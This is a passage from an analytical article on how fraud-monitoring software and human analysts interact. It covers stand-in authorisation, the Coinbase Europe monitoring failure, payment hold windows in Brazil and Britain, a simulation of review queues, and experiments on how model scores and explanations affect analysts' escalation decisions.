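Traditional stand-in authorisation follows rules that the issuer set in advance for whole groups of cards with the same leading digits, regardless of each account's history. Issuers tend to make these rules cautious. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, which describes a machine-learning replacement launched in October 2020, gives an approval rate of 67% during stand-in, compared with 93% when issuers decide for themselves. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, all 600,000 transactions were refused under the rules. An analyst who later saw one of those refusals in a customer's history could easily mistake it for a sign of earlier suspected fraud.

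Visa's replacement uses each account's history to predict what the issuer would have done. Visa says it "is not a fraud model", since issuers refuse most declined transactions for other reasons, such as a low balance or a spending limit. It matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, but if issuers approve 93% of transactions, a system that approved everything would match about 93% of their decisions. The 95% figure therefore can't show how well the model reproduces the small share of refusals that concern fraud. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization* advertises a comparable option that considers over 200 variables.

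A fraud score can also go missing while payments continue. In May 2023 the payments company Pomelo (2023) told its customers about a fault in several Mastercard services, including Decision Intelligence, which scores transactions for risk. After a partial repair, Pomelo warned that some customers might still see transactions without a score, although it expected no further effect on refusals. An analyst used to seeing scores only on suspicious payments might take a blank score to mean low risk, when in fact the risk has not been measured.

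Staff may learn about all of this late. On Visa's developer forum, someone posting as MAC in *VisaNet Connect* asked whether Visa checks that an issuer's system is working before sending it a payment, partly because an issuer receiving few requests can't easily tell a broken connection from a quiet period. A Visa support specialist answered that it does not. Visa reacts to time-outs and errors, though it does alert issuers to connection problems.

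Notices about individual payments can take much longer. Marqeta retries a failed message ten times, and each wait is four times as long as the one before, starting at four seconds and ending at just over twelve days. The eighth retry comes about a day after the first failure, and the ninth comes three days later. If an issuer's system recovered just after the eighth retry, its records could have a gap for those three days unless the issuer requested the missing messages itself.

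### A constructed example: settled, but believed held

In this simplified, hypothetical example, a payment scores in the review band, so the software holds it and puts the case on an analyst's screen. The hold has a timer. If the timer runs out before the analyst decides, the software makes the payment by default.

| Event | Payment | Screen | Analyst believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends the payment to review | Held | In review | Held |
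| Then: analyst approves | Settled | Approved | Settled |
| Or: analyst refuses | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Or: timer expires | Settled | In review | Held |

The last three rows are alternatives that each start from the first row. When the analyst acts, the payment, the screen and the analyst's belief change together, but when the timer expires, only the payment changes. The combination "settled, believed held" is therefore one step from the start, and it can occur even if the analyst forgets nothing and reads the screen correctly. A model checker of the kind described in the previous section would report the sequence "send to review, timer expires".

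The analyst's next action then has a different effect from the one intended. Pressing "refuse" would have stopped a held payment, but now it can only change the label on the case. If the software then displays "refused", the error is harder to find, because the screen shows the result the analyst expected even though the money has left the account.

The smallest repair is to change the display when the timer expires, so that the screen reads "paid, review still open" and the "refuse" button becomes "try to recover". This keeps any analyst who sees the new label from thinking the payment can still be refused. An analyst who opened the case before the timer expired may be reading a page that hasn't refreshed, so the software also has to update open pages or check the payment again when the analyst presses the button. Checking at the button press corrects the mistaken belief before the analyst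 closes the case, though it doesn't prevent it.

The other repair is to change the transition so that the payment is refused, not paid, when the timer expires. "Settled, believed held" then can't occur, however inattentive the analyst is. But if the screen still reads "in review", the new rule creates "refused, believed held", where an honest customer's payment fails while the analyst thinks there is still time to approve it. The default determines who is harmed by a missed deadline. The analyst can learn that the deadline has passed only from the display, so the display needs repairing whichever default the bank chooses.

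Stripe documents a real case with a similar result. Stripe may decline a payment but be unable to tell the card network, which then approves it. Stripe doesn't set the money aside, but the merchant might still collect it. A programme that treated Stripe's decline as final would count the payment as stopped when it could still go through.

### Coinbase Europe: faults that nobody could see in the alerts

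Coinbase Europe, the Irish subsidiary of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is a well-documented case of staff not knowing what their monitoring was doing. The software used fixed rules to monitor for money laundering, and no payment was waiting for an analyst's decision. In November 2025 Ireland's central bank announced a fine of €21.5 million in *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). Configuration faults in the monitoring system had left more than 30 million transactions improperly monitored over twelve months. They were worth over €176 billion and made up about 31% of the company's transactions in that period. The High Court has since confirmed the sanctions, according to the heading of the published notice.

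The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) explains what went wrong. Coinbase Inc., a sister company in the United States, ran the monitoring system for the whole group. The system applied 21 rules, or scenarios, five of which compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction with lists of addresses linked to high-risk activity. Three faults caused these five rules to miss some transactions they should have caught. The other 16 rules worked, so those transactions had received some monitoring.

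Reuters journalist Muvija M reported that Coinbase attributed the failure to three coding errors and said it had fixed them within two to three weeks of detecting them. One error, according to Banking Dive, made the software overlook wallet addresses that contained special characters such as "&". The dates in the notice support Coinbase's account of the repair time, but they also show how long the faults went unnoticed. The rules went into use in October 2020, and Coinbase Inc. found the first fault ten months later and the other two in April 2022, after more than seventeen months.

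After repairing the rules, Coinbase Inc. reran them on the transactions they had missed. It finished in August 2022 and identified 184,790 that needed further review. It didn't start that review until May 2023, and finished it in March 2025. The review led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports (the Irish term for suspicious activity reports), covering transactions worth over €13 million. Some of these reports came more than three years after the transactions. The Central Bank of Ireland says it can't tell whether any of the reported transactions resulted in a crime.

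The five rules had been faulty since they went into use. Until Coinbase Inc. found the faults, this was an undetected failure rather than mode confusion in the usual sense, since nobody had misread a display and the rules had not changed modes. An analyst reviewing alerts had almost no chance of noticing, because a transaction the rules had missed looked the same as one that had passed them. The alerts that did appear were genuine, and nothing in the queue showed that others were missing.

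After August 2021, one company knew about a fault, but Coinbase Europe, which was legally responsible for the monitoring, did not. It went on believing that the rules had screened its customers' transactions. Although this mistaken belief resembles mode confusion, "failed handover" describes it better, because no display caused it and the people who knew about the fault did not tell those who needed to know.

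Staff at Coinbase Europe did have some chances to find out that the monitoring had failed. The first came on 30 November 2022, when a presentation at a group meeting listed "the ERC-20 Lookback Exercise", the group's name for the review of the missed transactions. The minutes record no discussion of it, and an employee who had attended could not remember any. In February 2023 Coinbase Inc. asked Coinbase Europe to approve the use of an outside review platform and attached a detailed description of the project. The central bank concluded that this document contained enough information to show the failure, but Coinbase Europe asked no further questions until May.

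Coinbase Europe also had a large backlog of alerts, caused by a surge in customers, which made the faulty rules harder to recognise. The company had told the central bank about the backlog. Both problems led to late reviews and reports, but they carried different risks, because the software had already found the suspicious transactions in the backlog, while the faulty rules had made it miss others. In July 2023 the company's board received an update that attributed the high number of reports to the backlog and did not mention the faults, although some senior managers knew about them by then.

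Staff were also mistaken about what the regulator knew. In May 2023 an internal message said that the central bank was paying particular attention to the timetable for the ERC-20 project, but nobody had told the central bank that the project existed. Coinbase Europe's board learned of the faults on 27 October 2023 and the central bank on 21 November. The central bank treated the delay as an aggravating factor and increased the penalty by 5% before applying the settlement discount.

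Testing the rules could have exposed the original errors, whereas more careful work on individual alerts would not have. A tester can submit an invented transaction that involves a listed address and check whether an alert appears. Using an address containing "&" would probably have revealed the error that Banking Dive described. In its June 2021 guidance, the central bank already told firms to review and test their rules, scenarios and thresholds regularly. Coinbase Inc. found the second and third faults during a review by an outside company.

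## Alerts that expire before anyone reviews them

When software holds a payment and alerts an analyst, the analyst has a deadline for reviewing it, unlike with the money-laundering alerts in Bank of America's backlog. The number of alerts that expire depends on how fast they arrive, how long each review takes, how many analysts are working and how long the bank may hold the money (the hold window).

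### How long a bank may hold a payment

Some of the shortest hold windows apply to Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank runs. A Pix payment is final once it settles, and the central bank's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* normally allows 40 seconds from the customer's order to settlement. If the paying bank suspects fraud, it may take up to 30 minutes to authorise an order placed between 8am and 8pm on a business day, and up to 60 minutes at any other time. The bank must tell the customer about the suspicion and let them cancel while it investigates, which can end the case before an analyst opens it.

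Brazilian banks may use this window only for doubtful cases. If the suspicion is "founded", the bank must reject the payment at once. In its slides for the *Fórum Pix* (2025), a meeting with the industry, Banco Central do Brasil listed the lack of objective criteria for telling a founded suspicion from an ordinary one as a problem, and said it would write some. Without such criteria, one bank could reject a payment that another bank with the same evidence would put in a queue.

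Sources disagree about what happens to an undecided Pix payment when the time runs out. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Pix fraud in which the payment settles, and states that the regulation requires this. But the English translation of Article 38 of the Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020) requires the payer's bank to reject a payment if authorising it takes longer than the maximum time. The translation predates amendments made in 2025 and 2026, so the current wording may differ. Settlement on expiry is therefore best treated as an assumption of the simulator, not as an established rule of Pix.

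The bank that receives a suspicious Pix payment has more time. It can block the money in the recipient's account for up to 72 hours while it investigates, then must return or release it. Since September 2025 this has applied to business accounts as well as personal ones.

British banks must normally execute an outgoing payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to add up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, as DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) explains. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank that receives an order on a Monday has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted dishonestly. If it does, it can delay the payment until the end of Friday. If it misses the Tuesday deadline, it cannot use the longer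 delay, even if the payment later appears suspicious.

A British bank may use the extra days only to contact the payer, the police or other firms involved in the payment, and it must make the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this or the bank suspects that the payer is complicit. During the consultation, some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious on the last day but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the conditions under which a bank can refuse a payment. The guidance therefore sets no default, and the bank must choose whether to make or refuse the payment.

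The length of the window affects both how many alerts expire and what an analyst can do. Four days is enough to call a customer several times or wait for an answer from another bank. In Brazil, a half-hour queue can use up the entire daytime window before anyone looks at the payment.

### How PixSim models fraud and recovery

PixSim simulates Pix payments, including fraudulent ones, and the work of a team of analysts. A full-scale run has 1.08 million accounts and about 35.7 million transactions over 30 days. The fraud model trains on the first ten days, and Zeimarani and colleagues measure the results over the other twenty. Criminals in the simulation move stolen money through mule accounts, which exist to receive it and pass it on.

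The simulator's design reflects how quickly stolen money moves. In a case from the central bank's training material, four mule accounts forwarded five victims' money within two to four minutes of receiving it. The criminals moved R$863,000 through four stages in under five hours. In 2025, Brazil's procedure for recovering such money, the Special Return Mechanism, returned only about 9% of the value in the complaints that banks accepted. More than half of the value was not returned because the accounts no longer held enough money.

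Zeimarani and colleagues fitted four parameters to the 2025 recovery statistics: the share of legitimate payments that go to a randomly chosen account, the share of mules that are active, the probability that a receiving bank has already blocked the money, and the probability that criminals abandon a mule account after a report or a block. They then checked the fit on six runs with new random numbers. At full scale, without further adjustment, the simulated recovery rate was 9.6%, compared with 9.0% in the official figures.

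The model did less well on February to April 2026, after the recovery rules had changed, predicting a recovery rate of 11.4% when the actual rate was 14.2%. The researchers reported this misfit and did not tune the model to remove it. They point out that old and new procedures were running side by side in those months and that the accepted cases had become fewer and larger.

This calibration covers what happens to money after a payment settles. It doesn't test the review queue, because Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data on how long analysts take or how often they are right, so they assumed values for both. Their simulated analysts refuse 55% of the scam payments they review, 85% of account-takeover payments, 50% of refund-scam payments and 60% of payments involving a substituted QR code. With the assumed mix of frauds, the average is about 61%, so even when analysts review alerts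 in time, they let through roughly four frauds in ten. They also wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review.

### How many alerts a team can review

The simulated review times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 6 minutes and the spread on the log scale is 0.6, so about two thirds of reviews take between 3.3 and 10.9 minutes. A few take much longer, and they pull the mean above the median:

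mean = 6 × e^(0.6² / 2) = 6 × e^0.18 ≈ 7.2 minutes

At 7.2 minutes per review, one analyst working without a break can finish about 8.3 reviews an hour. Zeimarani and colleagues chose an alert threshold that would keep five analysts fully occupied, which means about 42 alerts an hour on average. Their standard team of six analysts can finish about 50 an hour. Three analysts can finish 25, or 60% of the alerts that arrive.

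These averages leave out the difference between day and night. Suppose 60 alerts arrive each hour during the day and 20 each hour at night. Six analysts on duty around the clock could handle the daily total, but during the day the queue would grow by 10 alerts an hour. After two and a half hours it would contain 25 alerts, half an hour's work for the team, so a new alert would reach an analyst just as its 30-minute window closed. At night, the same six analysts would be idle more than half the time. If the two shifts are equally long, nine analysts by day and three by night would require the same number of paid hours, and they could finish 75 alerts an hour by day and 25 by night.

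PixSim shows how large this effect could be. With a fixed alert threshold, 52% of alerts expired when analysts were spread evenly over the day. Staffing in proportion to the arrival of payments cut this to 2%, with the same total hours and the same fraud model. In smaller development runs, expiry fell from 42% to 6%. The percentages depend on the assumed review time, but any queue with a short deadline and volume that varies widely over the day will benefit from staffing that better matches arrivals.

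### The routing rules and what each one loses

Zeimarani and colleagues compared four main ways of routing payments.

- **Pass all** lets every payment through and serves as the baseline.
- **Budget threshold** sends payments above a certain score to analysts, up to a maximum number per hour.
- **Threshold plus block** adds a second, higher cutoff, above which the software refuses a payment without review. This is the fixed rule in the comparisons below.
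- **Capacity-aware threshold** raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows. It sends analysts fewer cases when they are busy, and lets the rest through.

Each figure in the table is an average over the same twenty simulated worlds. "Lost" is the share of the victims' money that neither the rule nor the recovery procedures saved, and "caught" is the share stopped before the victim's own payment settled.

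| Rule | Lost, six analysts | Lost, three analysts | Caught, six analysts | Caught, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Budget threshold | 40.8% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 22.2% |
| Threshold plus block | 12.1% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| Capacity-aware threshold | 22.1% | 31.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule lost 10 percentage points less than the queue-aware one (95% interval 9.1 to 11.0) because it refused the most suspicious payments outright and saved the analysts' time for the others. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule, and the queue-aware rule lost 0.6 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Halving the team improved the queue-aware rule's results relative to the fixed rule's in all twenty worlds.

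The simulation shows that a shortage of analysts removes the fixed rule's advantage, but not that it makes the queue-aware rule better at preventing losses. In an exploratory comparison of team sizes across ten worlds, the queue-aware rule lost 4.6 points less than the fixed rule when there were four analysts. Because the researchers noticed this only after looking at several team sizes, they tested it on ten further worlds with a criterion fixed in advance. The difference fell to 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.1, which did not confirm the queue-aware rule's advantage.

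A single bank, however, may care more about the "caught" columns. PixSim applies the same rule at every bank in the country, so a payment that gets past the victim's bank may still be stopped when a mule tries to forward the money. With three analysts, the fixed rule caught 24.4% of the victims' money at the first stage and saved another 27.4% at these later stages. The queue-aware rule caught 40.2% at the first stage. A bank acting alone could not count on other banks to stop the payments it missed, and Zeimarani and colleagues warn that simulated mules may be easier to detect than real ones. For an understaffed bank whose competitors do something different, the first-stage difference is a better argument for the queue-aware rule than the near-tie in total losses.

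### Why 77% expire when three analysts have time for 60%

If three analysts can finish 60% of the alerts, the expected expiry rate is the remaining 40%. In the simulation, the expiry rate was higher than the rate calculated this way for every team size below six. The table uses the first ten simulated worlds.

| Analysts | Share of alerts they have time for | Expired, fixed rule | Expired, queue-aware rule |
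|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All, with time to spare | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 58.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 77.2% | 11.7% |

Some of the excess comes from chance. Five analysts have just enough time on average, but alerts arrive in bunches, and analysts can't use idle time in a quiet spell to review alerts that haven't arrived yet.

Six analysts reviewed about 98% of the fixed rule's alerts in time, so those alerts can't require much more than six people's work. Three analysts should then have managed nearly half of them, but only 23% received a decision before the deadline. Neither chance nor the possibility that the rule sends more than 42 alerts an hour can explain this shortfall. The three analysts must have spent much of their time on reviews that came too late.

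Zeimarani and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the order of the queue is a likely reason. Their analysts always take the oldest alert first. When alerts arrive faster than the team can review them, the wait grows until it is almost as long as the hold window, so every alert that reaches an analyst is about to expire. Under the assumed distribution, a review that starts with four minutes left has only a 25% chance of finishing in time. Otherwise, the payment settles while the analyst is still reading, and the delay brings the next alert closer to its deadline.

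If this explanation is right, an overloaded team would do better to take the newest alert first. The alerts it reached would have nearly their whole window left, and the share of alerts that expire should fall towards 40%. Older alerts would expire unreviewed, but under the oldest-first order most alerts expire anyway, after analysts have spent time on them. The researchers did not test a newest-first order, and a bank that tried it would also need to consider the amounts at stake.

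The queue-aware rule avoids most of the waste by keeping the queue short. It doesn't add review capacity, and the payments it doesn't flag go through unreviewed. But analysts start each review with enough time to act on what they find, and they review the payments with the highest scores.

These results depend on the assumed review time. If reviews took twice as long and the same number of alerts arrived, six analysts would do about as well as three do now, and probably somewhat worse, because each review would use up more of the window. A bank can repeat the calculation with its own review times, including their spread. The spread matters because a bank that used the median instead of the mean would overestimate its capacity by a fifth.

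### When the queue-aware rule stops working

A queue-aware rule can choose the most suspicious payments only if their scores differ. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to the fraud model's scores to see what happens with a weaker model. They measured the model's quality by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

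The queue-aware rule lost 33.2% of the victims' money when the model's AUC was 0.90 and 74.6% when it was 0.87. At the lower AUC, more than 99% of its alerts expired, and the loss was almost as large as if every payment had been let through. The small decline in the model's quality had such a large effect because the rule was designed to raise its cutoff no higher than 0.999, and the noise had pushed many payments above that score. The software kept sending all of those payments to analysts, however long the queue became.

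A variant of the rule avoids this particular trap by alerting on a share of payments instead of a score. If *Q* alerts are waiting for *N* analysts, the share is

*k* = *k*₀ / (1 + 0.25 × *Q*/*N*)

where *k*₀ sets the share for an empty queue. With four alerts waiting per analyst, the software flags half the usual share. This version lost 40.7% at an AUC of 0.87, but it too collapsed when the AUC fell to 0.70. With a good model it did worse than the original rule, especially with three analysts, when it lost 8.5 points more.

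The fixed rule failed differently at an AUC of 0.70, where it refused every payment at the maximum score without review, including about 423,000 legitimate ones. Counting the assumed cost to those customers, this did nearly eight times as much harm as the total value of the fraud. At an AUC of 0.87, it was still the best of the rules, with 31.2% lost. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the results are better evidence of how the rules fail than of the exact point at which they fail.

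More fraud can have the same effect as a weaker model. When the researchers simulated five times as much fraud without changing the team or the rules, the queue-aware rule hit its ceiling again and 56% of its alerts expired. The share of alerts expiring would show this within hours, but loss figures would show it only after customers had complained. A count of wrongly refused customers would look reassuringly low. At an AUC of 0.87, the queue-aware rule wrongly refused only 29 payments in twenty days, because the analysts decided almost nothing in time.

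How well real banks' models score on this scale is unknown, so Zeimarani and colleagues describe the losses with the undamaged model as optimistic. When the model's AUC was 0.82, the fixed rule reduced losses by 27% compared with no intervention, a much smaller benefit than the first table suggests.

### Settling or refusing by default

PixSim always lets a payment settle if its alert expires before review. The best argument for refusing the payment is that a refusal is easier to undo. An honest customer can submit the payment again, while a victim of Pix fraud will probably never recover most of the money. Settling by default also gives criminals a reason to attack when the queue is long, and a gang could lengthen the queue by sending many small, suspicious payments at once.

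The argument for settling unreviewed payments by default is that most alerts are false. With the undamaged model, only about 6.3% of the fixed rule's alerts concerned a payment by a victim. Some of the others involved mules forwarding stolen money, but many were ordinary payments. With three analysts and a default of refusal, the software would refuse about 77 of every 100 held payments without review, including some from honest customers, because the bank had too few staff.

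The simulator's figures allow a rough comparison of the two defaults, although the researchers did not make one. The average victim's payment is about R$1,700, and about 79% of its value is lost if nobody intervenes. If 100 alerts expired and all the payments settled, victims would lose about R$8,500 (6.3 × 1,700 × 0.79). Zeimarani and colleagues put the harm of a wrong refusal at R$50 plus 2% of the amount, which averaged about R$80 for the payments their analysts wrongly refused. Refusing all 100 payments would cost honest customers at most about R$7,500 (93.7 × 80), and less if some of those payments came from mules.

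On these numbers refusal is slightly cheaper, but the margin depends on an assumed cost of R$50 that no one has measured. A late rent payment or an unpaid hospital bill could cost far more. Refusal looks worse for small payments, because the fixed R$50 might exceed the amount at risk. This suggests letting the default for expired alerts depend on the payment's size and score.

Refusing a payment may not stop the fraud either. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond by sending the money through another bank. The British guidance allows a bank to use the delay to dissuade the customer, and to keep trying after it has refused the payment. An automatic refusal when a timer runs out includes no attempt to dissuade the customer, who may then use another bank unless someone contacts them afterwards.

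## How a model's score changes the decision to escalate

An analyst who reaches a case before its deadline can still approve a fraudulent order without asking anyone else. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested whether seeing the fraud model's score affects the decision to escalate. Three professional analysts reviewed real orders from the online merchant's review band, about 500 in each condition.

The analysts first saw only the data on each order, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation listing the six features that had moved the score most. Three standard methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) produced these lists. To check whether the explanations' content mattered, the researchers added fake ones made from random features or from irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

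| What the analysts saw | Escalated | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and score | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| With a real explanation (range of three) | 2.6–3.2% | 57.7–67.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% |
| With a random explanation | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
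| With an irrelevant explanation | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

Analysts escalated less than half as often when they could see the model's score, and they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time, compared with 12% without it. Almost all the gain in accuracy came from refusing fewer honest customers. The merchant barely benefited, because a missed fraud costs it far more than a refused order. Revenue lost to wrong decisions fell from 9.5% to 8.9% of what perfect decisions would have earned, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

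Explanations made the analysts even more confident (36% sure with LIME) without significantly changing escalations or losses, and two of the three methods significantly slowed them down. Analysts shown fake explanations noticed that something was wrong, since they reported less confidence and rated the information much lower, but they did not escalate more. This should worry a bank that relies on analysts to escalate the cases they feel unsure about.

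### How escalated orders enter the results

The mean times include the ten minutes of a senior analyst's time that Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed for each escalation. This assumed time accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds in the first condition and 13 of the 51 seconds in the second. Without it, the mean falls only from about 44 to 38 seconds. So roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved come from the assumed time, and the analysts themselves became only slightly faster.

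The accuracy figures also treat every escalated order as correct. On the orders they did not escalate, the analysts were right about 75% of the time with the data alone and 82% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not publish the underlying counts, but the percentages are precise enough to estimate them.

| Outcome | Data only | Data and score |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds refused | 32 | 34 |
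| Frauds escalated | 3 | 3 |
| Frauds approved | 37 | 38 |
| Legitimate orders refused | 79 | 51 |
| Legitimate orders escalated | 26 | 8 |

On these numbers, the drop in escalations was harmless. The analysts stopped escalating 18 honest orders and still escalated three frauds, although three is too few to support a firm conclusion. The bigger problem is that they approved half the frauds outright, with or without the score. Making escalation easier helps with cases that an analyst doubts, but most of these frauds apparently didn't raise enough doubt.

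### The order of the conditions and the number of analysts

All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the score can't be separated from anything else that changed over time. They may have become more practised, or bored, or used to getting no feedback on their mistakes. They refused 22.4% of orders in the first condition, 17.0% in the second and between 12.2% and 15.5% in the later ones. If they were becoming more willing to approve orders, escalations could have fallen even if the score was useless. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect an order effect among the explanations, which analysts seemed to get better at ignoring.

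The usual solution, having half the participants start with the score, works poorly with three people, and only three analysts were available. The researchers therefore assigned orders to conditions at random instead of assigning people. Their statistical tests show that the results would probably hold for other orders reviewed by the same analysts, but not how a different team would behave. One of the analysts also said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available.

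### An earlier experiment in which the score did harm

The same three analysts had already reviewed orders from the same merchant in an experiment reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). Showing them the model's score cut accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%, the share of frauds caught from 35.9% to 25.0%, and decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

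The earlier setup was less realistic because analysts could only approve or refuse orders, and about half the orders were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud will do badly on such a sample, and the refusal rates support this. Analysts given only the data refused about 25% of orders when half were fraudulent and 22% in the later experiment, when 15% were, so they seem to have relied on their usual expectations about fraud.

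This explains why accuracy was low in the earlier experiment, but not why it was lower with the score. Part of the fall comes from the samples. Judging by the published rates, frauds made up about 46% of the orders in the data-only condition and 53% in the condition with the score. Since the analysts missed most frauds, this difference would account for three or four of the eleven percentage points lost.

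Part of the disagreement is still unexplained. If the analysts had made errors at the earlier experiment's rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone and 72% with the score. The data-only figure almost matches the later experiment's result, but the figure with the score is ten points below it. So the two experiments differ mainly in what the same people did with a score, and neither paper explains this convincingly. In both, analysts were faster when they could see a score, but Jesus and colleagues also began with the data-only stage, so practice may have contributed.

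### Automation bias, rare frauds and being out of the loop

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, would make an analyst approve a fraud because the score looked reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a reader study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

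When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. These are large effects among specialists, but readers in a real clinic might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Other research suggests the effect is often smaller at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on automation bias and found it weak or absent when specialists did a task from their own job. Much of the stronger evidence came from online workers with no stake in what they were judging. The findings on time pressure are also mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology.

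The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. This is relevant to escalation because escalating a case also takes extra work, while approving it takes one click. Neither fraud experiment can establish whether automation bias affected the analysts, because neither gave them deliberately wrong scores. A score from the middle of the review band is also a weaker cue than a radiology system's definite rating.

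When a target is rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to answer "nothing there". In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms also become rarer. An analyst affected in this way would therefore refuse fewer honest customers but miss more frauds.

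Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because better filtering makes the remaining attacks rarer and therefore harder for people to notice. Fraud software can lower the share of fraud in the analyst's queue by refusing obvious frauds, or raise it by approving safe orders. Fraud made up 15% of the merchant's review band, far above the rates at which the laboratory effects are worst. The rate also stayed about the same from stage to stage, so rarity can't explain why escalations fell when the score appeared.

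Someone who watches software do a job can also lose track of the job itself, which researchers call being out of the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to programmers who review agent-written code and find it hard to fix even simple mistakes. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested drivers whose automation failed without warning. An interface designed to keep them aware of the situation was associated with more successful takeovers. In the analysis, better awareness accounted for most of this association, and the interface had no significant direct effect beyond that.

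When software scores a fraud too low, nothing prompts the analyst to step in, just as nothing prompts a driver when a car's automation fails silently. The study by Amarasinghe and colleagues was unlikely to detect an out-of-the-loop effect, because its analysts had the full record of every order and worked under each condition only briefly. An analyst who spends months reading an agent's summaries and seldom opens the underlying records is at greater risk of this effect.

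### Recent experiments with security alerts

Banks began using agents in alert review before anyone had established how much the agents help the people who decide. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, written in July 2026, still said it was unclear whether an agent that investigates a case improves on the fraud model's own decision, and when a person should check the agent's answer. Researchers have run some small experiments on helping cyber-security analysts, who similarly gather evidence from several systems about alerts that are often false.

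*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at, presents evidence for and against each type of attack, and leaves the verdict to the user. When thirteen people without experience as security analysts used it, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and their time per alert fell by 24%. They benefited when the assistant made all its suggestions at once, but results were mixed when user and assistant exchanged suggestions over several rounds. The assistant had learned from simulated analysts because records of real investigations are scarce.

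*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Each of the 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, judged four alerts with each kind of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a display of the system's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale and 78% with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation. With both a confidence display and an optional rationale, they were right 82% of the time. Participants decided fastest with written rationales, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

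Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, included no condition without an explanation, so the experiment shows only that some kinds of explanation work better than others. It therefore doesn't contradict Amarasinghe and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were right, so readers can't tell whether participants were catching the system's errors or agreeing with it more often. The results do fit the interviews in which the fraud analysts said they wanted explanations they could check against the rest of the data, because a person can test the claim in a counterfactual.

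Neither experiment measured escalation, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to a fraud desk, where analysts are specialists, a customer may be waiting and the money may leave the account while they review the case. Collecting evidence for an analyst without giving a verdict would probably still help there, since fraud analysts also spend their time assembling records.

A security operations centre has tried a similar division of work outside the laboratory. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathered evidence and drafted reports while analysts kept the final decision. Its developers first used it in their own casework, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. Because use was voluntary and managers had judged who was experienced enough, a good result there would be weak evidence of how new recruits would do if they had to use such a tool.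 *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment with 40 participants but leaves it for future work.

### When a person must confirm every alert

Asking a person to confirm the software's alerts can lower the number of attacks that a system stops, even if the person is good at the job. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, show this with a simple model of a security team. If the software detects a share *P* of attacks, the analyst recognises a share *d* of those they review, and the analyst reviews a share *r* of the alerts, then

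final detection = *P* × [*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*)]

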